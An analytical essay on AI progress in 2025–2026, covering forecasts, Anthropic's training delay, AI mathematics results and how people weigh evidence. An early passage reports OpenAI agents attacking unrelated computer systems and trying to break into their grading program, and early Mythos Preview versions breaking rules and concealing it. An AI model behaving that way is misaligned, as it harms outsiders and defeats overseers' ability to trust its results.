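In September 2026, Dario Amodei went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the development of AI itself. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models.

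According to Amodei, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading their work. Individual agents gave up their own success for the group's. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

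The public evidence for faster progress was mixed when Amodei wrote this. Anthropic's index showed no acceleration beyond the jump in April. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic also reported that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of its pace, though it had seen "early signs of potential acceleration". But an index of released models is weak evidence of what a company is seeing internally. METR later examined internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the difference. These findings supported Amodei's claim about Anthropic more than the public scores had.

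The incident is a different kind of evidence. It shows that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, but not how often they do. The usual selection effect is also reversed, because companies like to publicise their successes and have reasons to keep failures quiet, so incidents like this one are probably underreported. Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI's methods.

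Anthropic had published something closer to a rate for a different kind of misbehaviour, in which early versions of Mythos Preview, in rare cases, broke a rule and then tried to hide it. The company's automatic monitoring found clear examples in fewer than one in a million transcripts of coding sessions. At one in a million, a company whose agents ran 100 million sessions a year would still have 100 cover-ups a year.

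Amodei's forecast also assumes that agents will behave no better as they become more capable. There is some reason to worry about this. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model so far but probably also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because people trusted it with harder work and its mistakes could do more damage. But nearly all of the worst incidents came from early versions, and further training seems to have removed the most severe behaviour. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", which suggests that its beliefs had changed as well as its public position.

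The incident alone is a strong reason to contain and monitor agents more carefully, however fast AI is advancing. It is a reason to slow down only when combined with the trend in agents' abilities. If agents improved slowly, companies could fix each fault while the damage was still small, but if their abilities are growing twice as fast as before, the next failure of the same kind may come from a much more powerful system. Amodei also argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not yet misbehave in the ways researchers now need to study.

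### The six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that no specific incident had caused the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that also rules out a credible concern that such an incident had occurred. Amodei had therefore explicitly denied that the delay was a sign that Anthropic had discovered something alarming.

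The announcement accompanied a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. He still rejected a complete halt, partly because he thought it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

Six weeks is a long delay for Anthropic, whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, but it has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model gives a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of two to three days, at most about 7% of the delay, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's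 other research continues during the delay, so much of what it learns will still be available when training starts.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The shorter wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every model and interrupts the use of AI to speed up AI development.

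The length of the training delay, two or three days, does not fully measure its effect. Amodei said he wanted to start the next training run with better security and alignment, and if that work succeeds, the benefit will last longer than the delay. Lifland welcomed the direction but thought that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped, which at least suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost it much.

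### The December cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them separately while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government before the announcement. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

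Outsiders can't plot a trend or calculate a success rate from these results, since they don't know what the models found or how many attempts it took. This matters less than usual in cryptography, because anyone who learns of a weakness may be able to exploit it, even if the model would fail to find it in another thousand tries. It matters more whether the weaknesses are real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

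Both companies also moved up their own switch to the newer standards, which they now plan for the first half of 2027. Replacing the cryptography in a large company's systems is expensive and disruptive, so this decision is better evidence that they take the findings seriously than the announcement is. But it would make sense even if their forecasts of AI progress hadn't changed, because they need to replace weak cryptography whether or not they expect AI to find another weakness soon.

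## Competition mathematics and famous theorems, 2025 to 2026

Hardly anyone can check the December cryptography findings, because the companies are withholding them. With most mathematical results, by contrast, people named the target years or decades in advance, and anyone with the right training or software can check the answer. That makes it easier to judge how much each result should have changed people's minds, even though the results of 2026 came very quickly.

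### Gold at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school students six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 points out of 42, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. That was the minimum score for gold that year.

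IT-Online reported that the IMO's coordinators graded Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its solutions, and announced its result two days before Google did. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that OpenAI's graders had not worked from the official guidelines. This is a fair complaint about the medal, since a one-point difference would have changed it. But OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could see that they were right. Neither company's grading showed how much computing or how many discarded drafts went into the solutions.

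In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that people first had to translate every problem into formal mathematical language, and that one of the two systems then spent three days on three problems. A year later the models worked in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit, which was a much bigger change than the seven-point increase in score.

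The gold also depended somewhat on which problems came up. Epoch AI lists three of the 2025 problems at difficulty 7, two at 8, and the last, which both models failed, at 9. It also gave the public version of Google's model two problems from 2024, rated 8 and 9, and the model failed all ten attempts at each. This is only weak evidence, because the public version was less powerful than the one that won gold and two problems is a very small sample.

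Few forecasters had expected a gold so soon. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance and looked for something to bet on. Christiano first put the chance of a gold by 2025 below 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking up real problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky said at least 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, put the chance at about 2%, and AI experts in the tournament put it at about 9%.

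Yudkowsky had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had. The result is some reason to trust Yudkowsky's view of AI progress more than before, but not much more, since both had thought a gold unlikely. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem by 2025, and neither company's model did.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold might raise the probability of transformative AI by 2040, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 25% to about 40%. The odds go from 1:3 to 2:3, which is again a ratio of 2. For these estimates to be consistent, a failure to win gold should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%. The near miss the year before had already provided much of the evidence, so anyone who had been paying attention should have changed their estimate by less than this when the result came in July 2025.

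### The unit distance result

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. More exactly, for every ε above zero, however small, it should stay below

*n*^(1 + ε)

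once *n* is large enough. The model proved that for some fixed ε it does not.

This was a general-purpose language model, and it used no mathematical software. According to Wiblin, the model listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, eliminated all but one, and pursued that one until it succeeded. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it. The proof was also laborious and borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. One mathematician had started on the same approach and given up. According to the Lean FRO, which develops the programming language Lean, people working with AI had turned the proof into 1.2 million lines of Lean by July, so that a computer can check every step.

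A commenter on the post *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had argued that in some areas, anyone who knows enough earlier results to combine will find research problems easier than the hardest Olympiad problems. The unit distance proof fits that description quite well.

Wiblin, recording on 3 July, thought it "very unclear" whether the result should bring forecasts of AGI forward. He expected success in mathematics because companies train their models heavily on it. OpenAI had also not said how many open problems it had tried to get this result, or how much computing it had used on them.

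Better evidence about success rates was already available. On 12 June, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model had solved six of the ten problems in First Proof, which no model had seen before. Top mathematicians would have done better. With only ten problems, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even 26% is respectable for research mathematics. First Proof was much less exciting than the resolution of an Erdős conjecture, but it provided the success rate missing from OpenAI's announcement.

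### Navier–Stokes and the October release

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, who would later announce the Riemann proof, posted a few lines of polynomials that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old proposal for a simple test of when one polynomial map can undo another. Checking a counterexample takes only routine algebra. Press coverage gave most of the credit to the language model involved, but the blog post *The tool is not the author* argued that the credit belonged to Alpöge, a number theorist with a Princeton doctorate.

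The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he and Alpöge had made on the problem, building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Hours later, OpenAI released a solution with a complete Lean proof. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) describes the heated public dispute that followed over the same question of what people and AI had each contributed. OpenAI was in a second dispute that month, over a record related to the twin prime conjecture that a human had only just set (Mackenzie, 2026, *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*).

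These disputes matter partly because a proof is weaker evidence of what AI could do on its own if people had already found the strategy.

OpenAI's mass release on 6 October was much better evidence on that point. Häggström counts 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* counts 377 results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt to a model. People contributed little beyond choosing the problems. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs that came with the papers and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Two of the results were different proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

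### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and conjectured that all of its zeros except some trivial ones lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close to its expected value as possible.

Anthropic had already tried to solve the problem. In August, it reported that it had asked Claude for a proof and instead got a smaller new result about the share of zeros that lie on the line. Its published materials describe a first round of 650 ideas, all of which failed, and a second round in which about 60 copies of the model worked together. Anthropic said the technique could not lead to a full proof.

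The approach that worked started from one of the results OpenAI announced on 6 October, and Alpöge's timeline ends with a proof 41 days later, on 16 November. According to the letter Alpöge published, Alpöge came up with the initial plan, which combined two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and found the corresponding situation in number theory. Claude then took over more and more of the work, and near the end it "far outpaced" Alpöge. Alpöge works for Anthropic, and so is an interested party, and no one else observed the work. The account is still believable because it gives a person a large share of the credit.

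Alpöge did not publish Claude's written explanations, which came to more than 250,000 pages. The proof came out only as 17 million lines of Lean. To accept it, a reader has to believe that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the code proves that exact statement, and that no bug in Lean let a false step through. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, had posted these four requirements eight days before the announcement, so nobody could have chosen them to suit the result.

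The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified all four the next day. Experts had long since vetted the formal statement, which came from a public library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of those programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

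De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and this one gave them none. Buzzard similarly remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians have good reason to be unhappy about this, but it has little bearing on what AI can do, because a correct proof is enough to show that. The proof also became easier to understand within days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines, and Rubinstein directed three AI models in writing a 265-page guide, though thirteen steps in the guide must still be taken on trust.

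A rival proof shows how useful the checking is. A 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared the same day as Alpöge's announcement. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### Whether Wiblin was too cautious

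Wiblin's verdict on the May result was reasonable in July, at least as a verdict on one success from an unknown number of attempts, but by November it looked far too cautious.

The missing number would have mattered less for predicting what came next. Take a model that solves a certain kind of problem only once in 1,000 attempts. A company that can afford 1,000 attempts at each such problem will solve a share of them equal to

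1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

provided the attempts are independent and every problem is within the model's reach. When a computer can do the checking, the failures cost only computing power. Undisclosed attempts were therefore a good reason to doubt that the May model was reliable, but a poor reason to doubt that many more theorems would follow. In the same recording, Wiblin said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not happened, "at least not yet". The Jacobian counterexample came sixteen days later.

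Wiblin had also said he would change his mind if a model showed the kind of flash of insight that even the best mathematicians rarely have. Alpöge describes something like it in his letter. The proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. The letter only partly meets Wiblin's test, because the test was about what the model wrote while it was thinking, which outsiders haven't seen.

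### What forecasters expected for Riemann

Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof stood at about 2035. If that means a 50% chance within nine years, at a constant rate, the chance in any given 40 days is about 0.8%. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a much lower figure of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated for that level of effort. Its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people seldom ask about such a short window unless they have heard something.

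Spreading the probability evenly over time is too simple, because a forecaster who expects AI to improve should assign less of it to the first few weeks. But the quasi-Riemann proofs, which had come out only six weeks earlier, were a reason to assign more to those weeks.

Yudkowsky pointed out that people had named this target decades in advance, but labs could still have tried it repeatedly, and Anthropic had made at least one attempt that failed. He also concluded that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The results of 2026 support the general claim well, at least within mathematics. The claim about improving AI is less certain because AI research is only partly testable. A computer can score a finished model on a benchmark, but nobody can check as quickly whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

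Ten days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic delayed its next training run, but Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons, so the dates alone don't show that the proof had anything to do with it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, wrote its rules before anyone expected AI to solve the problems. Its president said that it had not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

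### The P versus NP market

The prediction market on P versus NP moved much more sharply, rising from 5% to just over 50% in about a week. That takes the odds from 1:19 to about 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 19.

A ratio of 19 requires the week's news to have been at least 19 times as probable if someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as if nobody does. That seems too high. The news was improbable in either case, since someone could settle P versus NP in 2027 without anyone proving Riemann in November 2026. One number theorist also said that the Riemann proof contained basically all the number theory of the past 50 years. No comparable stock of methods exists for P versus NP, and complexity theorists have proved that several standard kinds of argument can't settle it. The proofs of its algebraic relative, which came out the same week, were more relevant and probably account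 for some of the rise.

Say that an AI strong enough to settle P versus NP before 2028 had a 50% chance of producing this sort of news by the end of 2026, and that otherwise the chance was 10%. The ratio is then 5. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much depends on the starting price:

| Probability before the news | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
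| 5% | 10% | 21% | 50% |
| 15% | 26% | 47% | 77% |
| 25% | 40% | 63% | 86% |

The table also shows how Mowshowitz could think, without contradiction, that the market had overreacted and that its old price had been too low. Someone who started at 15% and updated less than the traders did would have ended up close to their new price. Mowshowitz therefore had no strong opinion on the new price for 2028, and thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

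The prices for different dates were also hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days, which Mowshowitz considered too high. At that rate, the chance of an answer by the end of 2027 would be about 85%, not the 50% that traders gave. The prices are consistent only if traders suspected that somebody already had a proof and was about to announce it. That isn't absurd, since Alpöge had kept the Riemann proof back for four days. The writer Patrick McKenzie, whose post drew attention to the market, declined to bet partly because other traders might have better sources of gossip. The ratio of 19 may therefore reflect rumours as well as public results.

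Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reported a panic on social media that AI would solve P versus NP and break the encryption that protects banks. If P and NP differ, as Aaronson and most other specialists believe, a proof would not affect the encryption. Even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to break the encryption.

### The race for elliptic curves

On 19 November, the day before the Riemann announcement, Quanta Magazine published an article on elliptic curves under a headline about AI's current limits. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

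*y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*.

Its rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether rank has a maximum.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He sliced a complicated surface into infinitely many curves, all of rank at least 17, and searched them for rare exceptions with a much higher rank (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, reached 30 on 20 August 2026 and 31 three days later, according to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*.

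By October the record was credited to people again. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives the equation and 32 independent points on it, which anyone can check. The credit doesn't show how much AI helped the three mathematicians.

The records of 2006 and 2024 are far too few to establish a trend, especially since Elkies had raised the record from 24 to 28 in one step in 2006. If they did, Claude's curve of rank 31 would be about 34 years ahead of it. The searches of 2026 still relied on the technique that Elkies had introduced twenty years earlier, and they did not settle whether ranks have a limit. So AI had made an existing method much more productive without replacing it, in the same months that it was solving problems no one had been able to solve. The curves are therefore a reason to doubt that AI had become equally good at everything a computer can check. They are weak evidence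 about P versus NP, however, because three experts were able to rejoin the race within two months.

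## Whether the reactions matched the wider evidence

The traders who repriced P versus NP had to judge how much weight to give one week's results. IBM's managers had to make a similar judgment after *Jeopardy!*, as did DeepMind's after the match with Lee Sedol. The table compares the main episodes.

| Episode | Expected beforehand | Distance from trend | Main reaction | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
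| Machine translation, 1954 | Mostly theory, no working system | No trend to compare | Government funding | No useful general translation by 1966 |
| Watson, 2011 | Quiz clues too hard for computers | No trend to compare | IBM moved into medicine | Most of the health-data business sold in 2022 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | About 23% error, not 15% | 3 to 4 years ahead | Google bought the team | Neural networks took over the field |
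| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Superhuman Go between 2015 and 2024 | 4 to 6 years ahead | DeepMind took on protein folding | AlphaFold 2 |
| Dota 2, 2017–19 | Need for new algorithms | No trend to compare | Larger training runs | Scale also worked for language |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Similar accuracy in the 2020s, perhaps late | 2 to 8 years ahead | Free database, new drug company | Wide use in research, little effect on drugs yet |
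| ChatGPT, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in a week | Level with Google's models | Google merged its AI laboratories | Google had caught up by late 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Chinese models further behind | 2 months behind | Nvidia lost $589 billion in a day | Nvidia reached $4 trillion in July |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Another leap like GPT-4 | On trend | Talk of a stall | Progress continued |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Useful agents years away | 4 months behind | Programmers delegated whole projects | Stronger agents within months |
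| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Steady progress | 5 to 7 months ahead | Restricted release | Public model of the same class after two months |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | Proof around 2035 | No trend to compare | P versus NP market rose from 5% to over 50% | Not yet known |

The distances from trend are only roughly comparable because each uses a measure suited to its episode. Even so, the size of a reaction seems to have had little to do with how far ahead of trend the result was. Nvidia's record loss followed a model that was slightly behind trend, while Google reportedly paid only $44 million for the team behind AlexNet, which was far ahead of trend. Four of the twelve episodes had no usable trend, so people had to judge those results mostly by how impressive they looked.

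### How often trends break

An organisation that treats a demonstration as the start of a new era is assuming that an old trend has broken. AI Impacts looked for such breaks in 38 trends from the history of technology and found ten events that each made more than a century's worth of progress at once on some measure and clearly departed from an established trend (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

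About 32% of the trends had at least one of these large, clear breaks, but that doesn't mean that a third of all technologies do. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, as AI Impacts explains. Suppose that only 5% of all trends contain a large break, but people are ten times as likely to suggest one of those as an ordinary trend. The share of suggestions with a break would then be

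(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%.

So a true rate of 5% could easily produce a figure like the one AI Impacts found.

Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a break of even ten years. Progress in chess was so smooth that one point four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. But ten years is a strange threshold for today's AI, because a model could fall far short of it and still change the world. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or about a billionfold increase.

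The study's finding about growth rates is more useful for judging a demonstration. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change came with a sudden jump. Grace infers that a sudden jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that someone should check. In recent AI development, progress stayed fast after the first reasoning models but returned to its earlier rate after Mythos Preview.

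The Atlantic flight also suggests why steady progress can look sudden. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first crossed the ocean. Many famous AI demonstrations also depend on passing a threshold, such as beating a champion or completing a proof, so the underlying ability may have been improving for years before the public saw any result.

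An invention's fame is also a poor guide to whether it broke a trend. Penicillin is one of the most celebrated inventions in history, but AI Impacts found no break in the trends for American syphilis cases or deaths when it arrived.

### What forecasters expected

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 editions of a large survey of AI researchers. The survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 forecast, from 2,778 researchers, gave a 50% chance by 2047. The date moved thirteen years between those two editions, after moving only one year in the previous six.

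The same researchers hardly changed their forecasts for specific tasks. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for eleven of them it moved later. People who thought AI would overtake humans thirteen years sooner should presumably have expected it to learn these tasks quite a bit sooner too.

The wording of the question also changed the forecasts more than ChatGPT and GPT-4 apparently did. Half of the researchers named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of every task being automated, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, which implied 34 years. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the combined answer was 2116. Forecasts probably did get shorter after 2022, though, because even the 34-year figure was below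 that year's 37 years, which combined both wordings.

The new forecast still underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey that put the date at about 2054, slightly later than the 2023 forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a monthly survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of these problems by 2040. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

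Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did in a 2022 tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on three AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Both groups had expected green hydrogen to become cheaper, and carbon capture to grow faster, than they did, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the low AI forecasts. Across all the questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

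Todd scored forecasts for the following years and found much the same pattern. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, but they were only slightly off, as things they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen.

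The latest panel forecasts of AGI dates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it arrived, expected it in 2050. In nine months, experts had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

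The panel also forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, but that is only about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027, and at the recent pace it would take less than six months. The 2030 forecast therefore implies a sharp slowdown, which the experts may have had reasons to expect.

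### Forecasts that were close or too fast

Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey about that year. Most were fairly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
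| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on mathematics, too high on software bugs and far too low on revenue. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was likewise uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. So a good forecast for FrontierMath is only a limited reason to trust someone's view of when AGI will arrive.

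Some well-known forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. That is still a fairly good result for one of the most aggressive forecasts published. Some earlier AI forecasts on Metaculus were also far too optimistic. According to Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, when a forecast was too high, the true value was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the forecaster's range than anywhere else below the median.

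### Overreactions and late corrections

The best evidence of whether a jump in opinion was an overreaction is what happens afterward. If people overreacted, their opinions should tend to move back, but if they were correcting an old mistake too late, later events should keep surprising them in the same direction.

By this test, the panic over DeepSeek and the gloom after GPT-5 were both overreactions, because opinion reversed within months and the index had barely departed from its trend. The thirteen-year shift among AI researchers looks more like a late correction, and probably too small a one. Benchmarks and mathematics kept running ahead of their forecasts afterwards. (The 2050 date from the 2026 panel doesn't show that opinion moved back, because that panel consisted of different people answering a different question.)

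The second conclusion warrants caution because the surprises since 2023 aren't independent of one another, and because forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything can't be tested yet. A researcher could have greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath and still be right to forecast 2047 for that broader milestone.

Todd's explanation of the missed forecasts suggests how forecasters can end up correcting late. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This hedge was reasonable at first but became less so with each month of fast progress. Todd corrected it by the end of the year and reports better forecasts since then. Others waited longer. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November 2026, the day before the Riemann announcement,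 reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

The same people can therefore react too little to a trend and too much to an event. Psychologists and economists have found this combination in settings where the researchers know the right answer.

### Striking evidence and plentiful evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked students about a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun, without telling them which side. The students saw the results of some spins and said how confident they were that the coin favored heads.

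If both sides are equally likely to be the favored one at first, the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails came up:

odds that the coin favors heads = (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(heads − tails).

Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both give five more heads than tails, so both should lead to odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88% confidence. But the students' median confidence was about 93% after the five spins and only 60% after the 33. People paid too much attention to how extreme the result was, which Griffin and Tversky called its strength, and too little to the amount or reliability of the data, which they called its weight.

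A demonstration is usually like getting five heads in five coin tosses, while fifteen months of steady gains on an index are more like getting 19 heads in 33. The steady gains look dull but may be just as informative. That would explain why so many programmers ignored the index until Opus 4.5 did something impressive on their own computers.

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Cade Massey and George Wu studied how people judge whether a change has occurred. Participants watched someone draw red and blue balls, knowing that the source might switch at some point from a mostly red urn to a mostly blue one. They also knew the chance of a switch at each draw and how different the urns were. After each ball, they estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

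The right answer depends heavily on those background facts. If there is a 2% chance of a switch before the first draw, and one urn is 60% red and the other 60% blue, the probability of a switch after one blue ball is only 3%. If there is a 20% chance of a switch, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue, the probability after one blue ball is 69%. Participants adjusted too little for this difference. They overreacted most when changes were rare and the balls were poor evidence, and underreacted most when changes were common and the balls were good evidence.

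The same observer could overreact to a single launch and later underreact to a series of them. One launch-day impression is poor evidence that AI's rate of progress has changed, and a market that moves on it will often be wrong. By mid-2025, several reasoning models in a row had fallen on a steeper trend line, which was much better evidence. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how often the trend really changes. The trend-break study can't provide that frequency because its cases were chosen for being dramatic.

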